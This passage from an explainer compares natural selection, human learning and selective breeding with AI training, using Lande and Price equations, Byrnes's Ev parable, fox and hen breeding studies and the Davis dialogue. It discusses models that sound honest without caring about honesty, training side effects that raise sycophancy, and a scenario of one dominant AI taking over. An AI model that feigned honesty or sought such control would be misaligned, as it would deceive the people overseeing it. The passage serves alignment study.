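A man could father dozens of children by donating sperm, with very little effort. TekhneMakre counts the fact that few men are interested as evidence that humans missed evolution's goal. This is a much fairer test than the jar of DNA, because each child would inherit the man's variants and could pass them on. Cannell replied that some men go to great lengths to donate, and that a few have committed serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepts these men as exceptions, along with women who choose to have a dozen children, but thinks there are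 very few such people.

Soares asks readers of *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* to imagine giving up their lives in exchange for the greatest possible genetic fitness. Someone who cared about nothing else would find this a wonderful offer, and he expects most people to find it abhorrent. The fear of dying is not the whole explanation, he thinks, since he would gladly let something use his atoms to pursue his own deepest values. (He admits that he would also expect it to bring him back before long.)

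Yudkowsky imagines a treatment that replaces a child's DNA with tougher machinery, to test what parents would choose if technology gave them everything they like about children without the genes. In the 2023 interview, the interviewer suggested that the genes might lose nothing if the new material carried the same information. Yudkowsky said the treatment would rewrite the information completely. Parents who accepted it would then pass on none of their DNA sequences. By peralice's standard they might still have succeeded, because the child resembles them and could pass the resemblance on.

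One commenter on Grace's essay thinks this question has no right answer. Every gene that did well in the history of animals was made of DNA, so that history fits "copy your DNA" and "copy your heritable traits in any material" equally well. Developers can face the same ambiguity in situations that a model's training never covered, and they may not have decided which rule they meant.

The interviewer preferred to rely on the record so far, in which people still have children. Yudkowsky compared this to arguing in 2023 that it would never be 2024 because it never had been. The comparison overstates his case, since we understand calendars far better than we understand what parents would do with strange new options. But the record can also be badly misleading, and a forecaster who relied on it in 1800 would have missed the whole modern fall in births.

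The best measure for AI depends on how powerful the systems become and how many there are. Cannell's count suits a world of many AI systems with none in charge, where their quirks average out, although copies of one model would share the same quirks. In the dialogue he concedes that it suits a single dominant AI much less well. That case would be like one medieval person gaining the power to remake the world by magic. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50 and 90 per cent, so even his reading of human history leaves a 10 to 50 per cent chance of failure in that case. He considers a sudden takeover of this kind unlikely.

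### How genes keep brains and each other in line

Animals have generally behaved in ways that helped their genes spread for half a billion years, and the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks AI researchers should study how this happened. Engineers already borrow designs from nature. For example, some image-recognition networks copy the wiring of the visual cortex. Miller compares genes to people who may soon live alongside superintelligent machines. Genes are slow and can't perceive anything, yet they build brains that react in a fraction of a second to things no gene has encountered.

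A brain that learns from reward needs a way to determine what counts as a reward, and the environment doesn't provide this. Miller's example is a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Each creature had one network that chose its movements and another that rated its situation as good or bad. The genes fixed the second network, and during its life the creature learned to reach the situations that network rated highly. Tiwary and colleagues wrote the rewards for their virtual animals, but in this simulation the rewards evolved by selection. A creature with a faulty rating network could learn to run at predators, and further learning made it better at this. Such creatures left few descendants, and over many generations the ratings improved.

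Miller thinks selection succeeded by giving animals many separate drives, such as hunger, fear and parental care, rather than one general measure of fitness. Other animals could have exploited a general measure, and the animal itself could have found ways to feel successful without being so. This suggests that an AI with many specific values might be safer than one with a single ingenious score. But the method that produced these drives is much less attractive. Vast numbers of animals were born with different reward systems, and those with bad ones died, which is partly why animals today match their genes so well. Developers can tolerate many failures with small models but perhaps not with very powerful ones.

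Genes also compete with one another inside the same body. Most animals carry two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and put only one of them into each egg or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of being included, so a gene can't gain an advantage by excluding the other copy. It has to help the animal or its relatives reproduce, which generally helps the animal's other genes too.

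Some genes bias inheritance in their own favour. Certain house mice carry a block of linked genes called the *t* haplotype, which damages sperm that carry the other version of the chromosome. A male with one copy can pass it to more than 90 per cent of his young instead of half. Males with two copies are sterile or die as embryos. This harms the spread of most other genes in the mouse, so a variant elsewhere in the genome that restores even odds will tend to spread. Meiosis also makes such bias harder to maintain by swapping segments between paired chromosomes. A swap can separate the gene that damages other sperm from the one that protects against the damage, and sperm that carry only the damaging gene then die. The *t* haplotype survives largely because parts of it are inverted, which mostly prevents such swaps.

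Cannell cites defences against genes that copy themselves at the body's expense as a sign that selection guards against misalignment at more than one level. These defences are good but imperfect, since nearly half of the human genome consists of the remains of DNA that spread by copying or moving itself. Meiosis is a poor model for giving a mind the right goal, because genes have no motives to correct. It works by removing most of the gain from cheating, and it lasts because thousands of other genes do better when each copy of a gene has an even chance of being inherited. A developer could apply the idea by having AI systems check one another's work, but would need checkers that gain nothing by joining in the cheating.

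## How closely gradient descent resembles natural selection

Biologists have an equation for how selection changes a population, and it looks a lot like the equation for training a neural network. The geneticist Russell Lande published it in the 1970s. It gives the change, over one generation, in the averages of several traits at once:

$$\Delta \bar{\mathbf z} = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W.$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf z}$ lists the average of each trait, and $\bar W$ is the population's average fitness. The gradient $\nabla \ln \bar W$ contains one slope per trait, which measures how steeply fitness would rise if that trait alone increased. The matrix $G$ records how much each trait varies for genetic reasons and how far the traits vary together. Gradient descent changes the parameters $\theta$ of a network by

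$$\Delta \theta = -\eta\,\nabla L,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The minus sign appears because training lowers a loss, while selection raises fitness. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent".

The matrix $G$ has no counterpart in the training step, and it can have odd effects. Suppose selection favours more of one trait and, half as strongly, less of another, but the same genes tend to increase both. Then

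$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\ 0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second trait rises even though selection opposes it. Selection against it would lower it by 0.5 on its own, but selection for the first trait raises it by 0.8 through the shared genes.

This happens in real animals. In 1976 biologists measured 634 medium ground finches, and only 15 per cent survived to the next year. According to LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, selection favoured heavy birds with deep bills. Among birds of the same weight and bill depth, it slightly favoured those with shorter bills. Average bill length still rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres by 1978, because birds with genes for long bills also tend to have genes for deep bills and heavy bodies.

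Lande's equation also makes fairly good predictions over a few generations. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* (Zu, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a fast-growing relative of the turnip that bumblebees had pollinated for nine generations. The equation correctly predicted the changes in plant height and in nine of twelve flower scents, but overestimated the changes in flower size. For three of the scents, genetic links with other traits made up for direct selection against the scent. In another experiment, the researchers bred plants for height, which changed $G$ itself. Tall lines ended with about an eighth of the inherited variation in height that unselected lines had, so selection can use up the variation it depends on. In training, developers choose the step length and can change it at any time.

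### Side effects in networks

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its own slope, so at the level of parameters it has no side effects like the finches' longer bills. But developers care about behaviour, and many behaviours depend on the same parameters, so training one behaviour can change others.

A toy model has two parameters and two behaviours. The first behaviour, warmth towards the user, equals $\theta_1$. The second, agreeing with the user's mistakes, equals $0.8\,\theta_1 + 0.6\,\theta_2$. Training rewards warmth with a slope of 1 and penalises false agreement with a slope of −0.5. The slope for $\theta_1$ is then $1 - 0.5\times 0.8 = 0.6$, and the slope for $\theta_2$ is $-0.5 \times 0.6 = -0.3$. After one step with learning rate $\eta = 1$, warmth has risen by 0.6. False agreement has changed by $0.8\times 0.6 - 0.6\times 0.3 = 0.3$, so it has also risen, even though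 training penalises it.

These are the same numbers as for the two traits, and the reason is general. If $\mathbf y$ lists a network's behaviours and $J$ records how strongly each behaviour depends on each parameter, a small training step changes the behaviours by about

$$\Delta \mathbf y = -\eta\, J J^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\mathbf y} L.$$

The matrix $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ plays the same role as $G$. An off-diagonal entry is large when the two behaviours it relates depend on the same parameters in the same way. Real networks have far more behaviours than anyone scores, and researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour well beyond that task.

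A side effect that training penalises may not last. Once the model is warm enough, the remaining pressure is to reduce false agreement, which training can do by changing $\theta_2$. Similarly, genetic correlations usually bend or slow a population's path to a fitness peak, though they sometimes lead it to a different peak. Side effects that nobody scores are more worrying. If training had ignored false agreement, the same step would have raised it by 0.8.

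### One equation for many kinds of learning

Lande's equation follows from a more general one that George Price published in 1970:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here $w$ is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The first term is the change due to individuals with some values of the trait leaving more offspring. The second is the change due to offspring differing from their parents. If 10 per cent of wolves have long legs and raise three pups for every two that other wolves raise, their relative fitness is $1.5/1.05$, or about 1.43. The first term is $0.1 \times (1.43 - 1)$, or about 0.043. If pups inherit leg length exactly, the second term is zero, and the long-legged share rises by 4.3 percentage points.

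The biologist Steven Frank starts from Price's equation and arrives at a single formula for a wide range of learning methods. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

$$\Delta\theta = M\mathbf f + \mathbf b + \boldsymbol\xi.$$

The force $\mathbf f$ is usually the slope of performance. The metric $M$ stretches or shrinks the step in different directions, the bias $\mathbf b$ includes effects such as momentum from earlier steps, and $\boldsymbol\xi$ is random noise. In natural selection, $M$ is a matrix describing how traits vary together. In plain gradient descent, $M$ is a constant. In Newton's method, which finds the top or bottom of a curve, $M$ is calculated from the curvature. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, adds momentum and adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

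The shared formula gives little reason to expect evolution and AI training to produce similar minds. Frank describes it as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis, and it also covers Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It covers Newton's method too, and nobody takes human contraception as evidence that using Newton's method will produce proxy goals.

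Grimmer objects that Frank's formula can be used to break a method into its parts but not to determine whether the method faithfully simulates evolution. *Direct From Darwin* provides a test for this. Gradient descent passes if its random noise matches the variation that new mutations add, minus any increase in the simulated population's variation. Many refinements of gradient descent also pass, but Adam passes only if its momentum is changed. The proof applies to organisms that reproduce asexually and whose genes can take any value on a continuous scale, so it doesn't cover humans, who meet neither condition.

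### When mutation and selection follow the slope

The AI safety researcher Oly Sourbut has argued that under certain conditions natural selection simply is a form of stochastic gradient descent, the version that estimates the slope from random samples. In his simplest model, a parent has two offspring with small random mutations, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. The average step then points up the slope of fitness. The proof needs all of these conditions:

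- The genome determines fitness in a fixed way, so the environment and the other organisms don't change it.
- The genome is a fixed number of continuously varying quantities.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- The population has only one or two members.
- Genes never mix between lineages.

Sourbut acknowledges that none of this is wholly true of nature. He also sketches a version with a larger population in which genes mix. This version requires that every mutation can eventually reach the whole population, which rules out new species.

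*Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) helps explain why selection can follow a slope that nothing calculates. It considers a program that makes several randomly altered copies of a network and keeps the best one, unless the original was better. Each random change is partly along the slope and partly across it. When changes are small, only the part along the slope noticeably affects the loss, so the best copy is the one that moved furthest downhill. The sideways parts are random and cancel out over many runs. In a test on a network with 241 parameters, the average of 480 runs closely followed gradient descent until the slope became too shallow compared with the size of the changes.

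The sideways movement does slow the program down. One might expect the delay to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which would make selection hopeless for large networks. Whitelam estimates that for a single altered copy per generation it is instead

$$2\pi\,\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. In neural networks a few directions curve sharply and most are nearly flat. With the range of curvatures that researchers have reported, the formula gives a delay of between about 25 and 2,000 times for a network with a billion parameters. If every direction curved equally, it would be about 6 billion. This is a scaling argument rather than a strict proof, because it assumes a simple bowl-shaped loss.

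The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist objects to calling this an equivalence. The noise in gradient descent comes from using a random batch of data, so it reflects patterns in the data. If two parameters always respond together to certain sentences, a batch that happens to contain many such sentences will push both the same way, whereas Sourbut's mutations push them independently. Ordinary gradient descent also takes longer steps where the loss is steeper, but *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) had already shown that if a program accepts only mutations that don't increase the loss, its step length hardly depends on the steepness.

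Sourbut concedes both points but thinks they make little difference to the conclusions people want to draw. He adds that a more realistic model of selection would have correlated noise too. But nostalgebraist's more serious objection is that the model's assumptions guarantee the result. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so any procedure that prefers improvements will follow the slope on average.

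This last objection seems right to me as a limit on what the mathematics can show, though I would put it less dismissively.

The equations describe how parameters or traits change, and they apply to any process that improves a score locally, without planning ahead. They support the idea that selection and training both reward results regardless of motive. They don't determine what kind of mind a given set of parameters or genes will produce, and selection and training differ a great deal in this respect.

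Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks the likeness still explains several facts about networks. A species adapted to one niche does badly elsewhere, just as a network can do badly outside its training data. Species often lose organs they no longer use, and a network trained on a new task often loses an old skill. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when there is no antibiotic, and networks hardened against malicious inputs usually perform a little worse on normal ones. The LessWrong writer 1a3orn replies that such parallels are easy to find after the fact. He prefers comparisons with the brain, which have given engineers ideas, such as having a network replay old experiences as the hippocampus seems to do.

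### How much a genome and a network can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemicals and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, roughly 1,000 times as much as the genome.

These figures measure storage rather than useful content. Much of the genome is repetitive, and most of the rest builds livers, bones and other things that a language model doesn't need. Much of a language model's capacity is presumably used to store facts about the world, which people learn after birth. Even so, the genome is far too small to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, a limit known as the genomic bottleneck. It has to specify rules by which a brain grows and learns instead.

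The two processes also learn at very different rates. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection gained only a handful of bits of information per generation in human ancestors. Gradient descent computes a slope for every parameter each time it processes a batch of text. They conclude that gradient descent learns far more from a thousand batches than selection adds to genes in a thousand generations.

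Natural selection has the advantage that it can change how the whole organism develops, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a structure that engineers have fixed. Llama has 126 layers, each of which performs about four operations in sequence, so it can take only about 500 consecutive steps before it must produce the next piece of text. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this limit made the models of 2024 huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, although they thought this was already less true of the models of August 2025. A model can also get around the limit by writing out its reasoning and building on what it has written.

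1a3orn draws a different lesson from the same limit. A mutation that changes one protein may alter a brain in ways that take millions of consecutive steps to play out, and this requires nothing extra of the genome. In a network, many short sequences of steps are easier to implement than one long one. The two processes therefore differ in which solutions are simple, so that natural selection easily produced creatures with their own goals doesn't show that gradient descent will easily produce networks with them.

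### Whether the bottleneck made people kind

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is more worrying because its developers don't face this bottleneck, even though it was a handicap for evolution. Early humans did better if others saw them as good friends. The genome was too small to hold detailed instructions for seeming friendly in every situation, and genes that produced real friendship were a simple way to get the same effect.

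Yudkowsky and Soares explain honesty similarly. An ideal schemer would lie only when lying was safe and worthwhile. Human ancestors needed to look honest long before they were clever enough to judge this, and the genome couldn't hold complete rules for when to lie. Selection therefore sometimes produced people who care about honesty for its own sake. But gradient descent can give a model an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so the model can sound honest in each kind of conversation without caring about honesty in general. They conclude that even an AI raised in a simulated tribe of hunter-gatherers would probably not turn out like us.

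*Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, guesses that empathy comes from how people predict each other. Predicting what other people will do is hard, but a person can use their own, similar brain as a model. The imitation isn't perfectly separate from the person's own feelings, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI that starts from random numbers has no such brain to reuse, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

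One reply is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of friendship and honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They are right that a model's ability to describe kindness is poor evidence that it is kind. But learning to imitate people may still affect how a model itself behaves, especially when developers then train it to act as one particular honest and helpful character.

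The genome bottleneck also can't explain human kindness on its own. Lions have a genome of about the same size, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. A small genome must have combined with the particular social life and brains of our ancestors to make people kind. Extra room doesn't always lead a network to learn cases separately, either. Larger language models have more space to memorise their training data than smaller ones, yet they generally do better on new tasks.

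Critics of the evolution argument start from the same difference in capacity and infer that developers have more control. Genes can affect what a person values only indirectly, for example by building a tongue that detects sugar. They can't directly alter an adult brain's representation of honesty, because it forms during life and in a slightly different place in each person. Gradient descent changes the network's thinking directly, by adjusting the parameters that produced a bad answer.

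The AI researcher Quintin Pope adds that selection can only act on differences between individuals, and no ancestor valued inclusive fitness more than another, since none had the concept. In Lande's equation, the entries of $G$ for such a trait are all zero, so the trait does not change, however strongly selection would favour it. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, noting that wanting fitness would have required an inborn model of heredity, which would take a lot of genome to describe.

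Both sides have a point. Direct access to the parameters gives developers much finer control over what a model does in the situations they train it on, but less control over which of several internal routes produces that behaviour, because the training step depends only on the score. A model that is honest because it cares about honesty and one that has memorised when to sound honest would get the same score if they gave the same answers. The critics' argument is therefore strongest where training covers a wide variety of situations, because memorising separate patterns then becomes harder relative to learning a general rule.

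### Evolution as the designer of a learner

A more basic objection is that the usual analogy compares training to the wrong process. Natural selection gave people the capacity to learn and the enjoyment of sweet, fatty food, but they learn to want ice cream by eating it and enjoying it. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain, made the general case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as versatile as a person.) He proposes that training corresponds to within-lifetime learning, and that the engineers who write the training program correspond to evolution.

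| In biology | If training corresponds to selection | If training corresponds to a lifetime's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing and testing code |
| The genome | The trained parameters | The code, including the rewards |
| Learning during life | Learning within a conversation | Gradient descent |
| What an adult thinks and does | What the model does as it runs | What the trained model does |

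Byrnes gives an engineering reason for his version. An automatic search is useful for finding something complicated but quick to run, such as a program that recognises trucks, because a computer can test it millions of times. Learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles but can take weeks to run on a very large computer, so engineers have invented them directly, much as the Wright brothers invented their aeroplane. He expected AGI to be invented the same way.

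He also expected AGI to keep learning as it worked, as people do, and doubted that a system like GPT-3 would be enough. His picture only partly fits today's leading models. Engineers did invent gradient descent and the layout of the network, but training also finds much of how a model reasons, in a form that researchers struggle to understand. The parameters usually stay fixed while the model answers, though a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, which is a little like learning during life. Its training seems to resemble evolution in some ways and a child's learning in others.

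Researchers disagree about how much of human nature evolution specified directly. Byrnes, answering a question by CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, wrote that selection mostly designed a learning algorithm, including its structure and rewards. He contrasted this view with that of a school, including Cosmides and Tooby, that gives less weight to learning during life, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. If that school is right, selection shaped human motives in some detail, so comparing selection with AI training makes more sense.

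Pope (2022) applied Byrnes's point to values. He argued that human learning is better evidence than evolution of how training shapes values, partly because it resembles training more closely. There are also billions of people to study, each with slightly different genes and experiences, whereas humans evolved only once. We can watch people learn today and run experiments on them, but we cannot observe the savannah of 100,000 years ago. He guessed that about 60 per cent of our evidence on the question should come from human learning and 4 per cent from evolution. He later said he had moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

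Pope finds human learning more encouraging than human evolution because people tend to value the sorts of things they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't choose a future without any, even if they had the power to bring one about. But people don't simply want reward either. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a member of their family. So learning within a lifetime, like evolution, produces minds that pursue something other than what trained them, though the result looks much more predictable and, in this case, much nicer.

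One commenter asked Pope to imagine a snake with human intelligence that grows up among people and attends chemistry lessons. Pope agreed that it would probably value very different things from humans, because it would lack human rewards. The figure of 4 per cent measures how useful evolution is for predicting AI, not how much evolution contributed to human values. Developers who rely on the comparison with childhood still have to choose the rewards, which evolution supplied for humans, and a poor choice could produce an AI with values very different from human ones.

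### Ancient and modern people as separate training runs

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the move from ancestral to modern life as a distribution shift. Pope objects that no individual went through it. A hunter-gatherer learned what to want from an ancestral environment, while a person in a modern city learned from a life with supermarkets. These are separate training runs on different data, so it is unsurprising that their results differ. The evolutionary case would match the worry about AI only if the same trained individual had behaved one way during training and another after release.

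This is a good objection to one common version of the evolution analogy. Adults who want ice cream learned to want it by eating it, rather than bringing desires from the savannah that went wrong in a new environment. If a developer trained one model on fruit and another on ice cream, nobody would call the second model's preference for ice cream a failure to generalise.

But the two training runs share the tongue and the brain's reward system, which selection shaped in the old environment. These met the new environment without any chance to adjust, and the mismatch with fitness comes from them. AI developers can run into the same problem when a reward model scores answers unlike any that people compared. The environment also sometimes changes within a person's lifetime. People who were already adults when sucralose first went on sale, for example, liked it without having to grow up with it.

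### The designer who was still surprised

Byrnes agrees that learning during life is the better comparison but thinks it still supports a fair amount of pessimism. He asks readers to imagine that an intelligent designer called Ev, rather than evolution, made humans about 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high inclusive fitness, so she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and works out sensible rewards. She makes injuries painful because she doesn't want them to get hurt. She also wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sugar detector on the tongue and makes its signal pleasant, especially when they are hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts a few settings, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

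When she looks again, they have invented ice cream, and some of them are worrying about the position of Jupiter or choosing tattoos. She gave them a drive to explore so that they would learn about the land around them, but it keeps many of them indoors, exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take a drug to reduce it. All of this makes sense in hindsight, but Ev would have found it very hard to predict, even though she wrote every reward herself.

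In this version, Ev stands for the programmers, and a human lifetime stands for the training of an AI. Because Ev plans ahead, evolution's lack of foresight no longer matters, and she could presumably have avoided crude mistakes. Byrnes concludes that developers who carefully design an AI's rewards should still expect to be surprised by what it ends up caring about, particularly if it can invent new technology.

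Ev's results are surprising but not very bad by most human standards. Part of her trouble is that she wanted something as unusual as inclusive fitness. If she had wanted people who were curious and enjoyed their food, she might be fairly pleased with video games and ice cream. She also made her task harder by leaving. A designer who checked every few years could have seen the first ice-cream parlour and changed the rewards, as long as her humans let her. Byrnes thinks there will probably be AIs that act for long periods and invent things without people knowing the details, and whose developers would be much more like Ev.

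## Selective breeding and how much control developers have

Several critics of the argument from evolution prefer to compare AI training with selective breeding, in which a breeder chooses the traits and the environment. They prefer this comparison because a breeder stays involved, inspecting every litter and deciding which animals will have young, whereas Ev planned ahead but then left her humans alone for 100,000 years.

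Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, put the case briefly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour we see in humans now. If the smartest of the friendly ones then ran the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

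The breeders in this story are never much less intelligent than the people they judge, because each generation supplies the judges for the next. They also want something fairly simple. In an earlier discussion, Christiano compared training an AI to be corrigible with breeding an animal to be docile, which he thinks is much easier than breeding one to care about a precise, complicated goal.

A LessWrong writer took the comparison further in 2026, arguing that a dog's lack of interest in maximising its fitness is no sign that the breeding failed. People selected dogs for behaving well in the homes and farms where they kept them, not for reproducing in every possible environment. The writer also thinks breeding is a closer comparison than human learning in one respect, because breeders and AI developers can both choose what to reward. Some people enjoy cruelty, and nobody can choose what a human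 brain finds rewarding.

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Human learning | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone choose what to reward? | No | Yes | Only partly | Yes |
| Does someone choose the surroundings? | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Does each step adjust the individual's own thinking? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

AI training has the most favourable answer in every row. But choosing which traits to reward helps only if developers can recognise those traits, and breeders have had mixed success at recognising the traits they wanted.

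### Dogs and foxes

Dogs are the encouraging example of selective breeding. They have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and they have a strong oxytocin response to seeing a human face. Most breeds rarely attack people without provocation, and many of those that do were bred for aggression. Breeders have also produced dogs small enough to sit in a teacup, which would not survive long in the wild.

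Breeders also got some traits they did not want. They bred pugs and bulldogs to have flat faces because they liked the look, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe. In a 2010 survey of British breeders, Evans and Adams found that more than 80 per cent of bulldog litters were born by caesarean section.

There are good records of how foxes were domesticated, whereas nobody recorded how wolves became dogs. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. An experimenter tested each pup by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The researchers bred only the tamest animals, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They did not train the foxes and strictly limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from their genes.

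Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work after Belyaev's death, described an "elite" class of foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. This class made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by 1999, after 40 years and some 45,000 foxes. A separate line bred for aggression became more aggressive.

Some of the tame foxes also had white patches, floppy ears or curly tails, and many accounts describe these traits as by-products of selection for tameness. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in 2019. The farm foxes descended from animals in eastern Canada, where farmers on Prince Edward Island had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs show that some foxes there had white patches decades before Belyaev started his experiment. Trut and her colleagues rejected the comparison between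 the two populations.

The criticism weakens the claim about floppy ears much more than the result about tameness. But it does mean that Belyaev started with farmed foxes, not wild ones. Farmers had already spent decades breeding from animals that could tolerate cages and people, which may partly explain why his foxes changed so fast. Post-training may have a similar head start, since pretraining has already given the model many examples of helpful people to imitate.

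### Hens and beetles

Breeders of laying hens can easily measure egg production, and more than 20 years of selection raised it significantly in one commercial strain. According to *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*, deaths from aggression and pecking also rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks.

A hen in a crowded cage can lay more eggs by taking food and space from her neighbours. Geneticists call the influence of an animal's genes on its companions a social genetic effect. If $A_D$ is the effect of a hen's genes on her own egg count and $A_S$ is their effect on each companion's, then her genes change the total for a cage of $n$ hens by

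$$A_D + (n-1)A_S.$$

Suppose a gene for bullying makes a hen lay 10 more eggs a year and makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 3 fewer. Its net effect on the cage is $10 - 8\times 3 = -14$ eggs a year. A breeder who picks the best layers will pick the bullies. Once every hen carries the gene, each gains 10 eggs by bullying and loses 24 by being bullied, so selecting for egg production has left each hen laying 14 fewer eggs a year than her peaceful ancestors did.

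The obvious remedy is to select whole cages. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed each family of hens with the same father in one cage and kept or rejected the family as a unit. The criteria were survival and egg production, according to Craig and Muir (1996), a companion study of the birds' behaviour with the same title. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* notes that by then the hens in groups of nine were dying at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone.

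A popular version of this experiment, in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*, compares breeding from the best hen in each cage with breeding from the best cages. Muir's own summary compares hens bred from the best cages with unselected hens. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that choosing a better measure works, but the evidence that the usual measure makes hens aggressive comes mainly from commercial flocks, and it is mixed. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites work in which selection for egg output made hens more aggressive, but also a study in which selecting young poultry for body weight reduced fighting. We therefore can't predict which side effect will occur just from knowing that a breeder selects for production.

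Selecting by group does not guarantee a pleasant result either. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade started colonies of flour beetles with 16 adults each and counted the beetles 37 days later. In one treatment he founded new colonies from the largest colonies, and in another from the smallest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, colonies averaged 178 beetles when he selected for large size and 20 when he selected for small size. The small colonies stayed small partly because the beetles ate one another's eggs and larvae, whereas some biologists had expected selection for small groups to make animals restrain their breeding.

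Breeders have real control over the traits they select. Wade wanted small beetle colonies and got them, and Muir wanted hens that survived in groups and got those. How far breeders can rely on this control depends on what they measure, as Wade's beetles show, and on whether the animals later live in conditions like those in which they were selected. A breeder who tests hens one to a cage will see no bullying, however well they measure egg production, and may be surprised when a farmer houses nine together and they bully each other.

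A MIRI staff member, responding to the breeding analogy on LessWrong, thinks developers have blind spots that they will discover only when one of them matters. He compares them to deer, which can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see but didn't constrain how they look to everyone else, so tigers can be bright orange. He adds that dog breeders start with an animal whose body and instincts they already know and which changes only a little per generation, whereas nobody knew neural networks that well before starting to train them.

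### Dense and sparse supervision

Simplicia, the optimist in Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, accepts that breeders can be surprised, but she blames the surprises on people not thinking carefully about what they are selecting for. She also thinks deep learning gives developers a much better tool than breeding because it lets them supervise more densely.

Supervision is sparse when the outer process gives only occasional, overall verdicts. Natural selection is an extreme case, since the only feedback is how many copies of a gene survive, which doesn't show which behaviour was responsible. If many sets of drives would do equally well, the one that evolves depends on accidents of the ancestral environment. Supervision is dense when the process specifies the desired output in great detail. Belyaev and Trut had some 45,000 foxes to judge over 40 years, while pretraining scored GPT-3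 on about 300 billion pieces of text. Simplicia points out that no breeder could produce a dog that speaks fluent English, whereas developers start with random parameters and get a model that does.

She adds that networks tend to learn simple functions that fit their data, which is probably why they generalise at all. In her favourite example, researchers trained a small network to do addition in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They then examined its insides and found that it had learned a real method for this kind of addition.

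Doomimir, the pessimist, accepts the arithmetic. He says it applies to one kind of data, one kind of test and one way of searching for programs, and doesn't show that a system will want what the people who assembled its data hoped it would. For the same reason, selective breeding doesn't reassure him, and he cites the bullying hens and the cannibal beetles. He also argues that a future people could survive in might require fixing 100 bits of an AI's goals, which is like picking one possibility out of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. He thinks present methods might supply a few of those bits.

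Since the training data contains vastly more than 100 bits, any shortage must be of examples that distinguish the intended goal from its alternatives, such as helping users from merely pleasing them. Even a few conversations in which the more helpful response is not the more pleasing one are very informative, if the people scoring them can tell which response really helped. Dense supervision therefore gives developers very good control over distinctions that they have thought of and can judge. Simplicia replies that the target may also require less precision than Doomimir supposes, just as a good approximation of a lost Shakespeare play would still be worth having.

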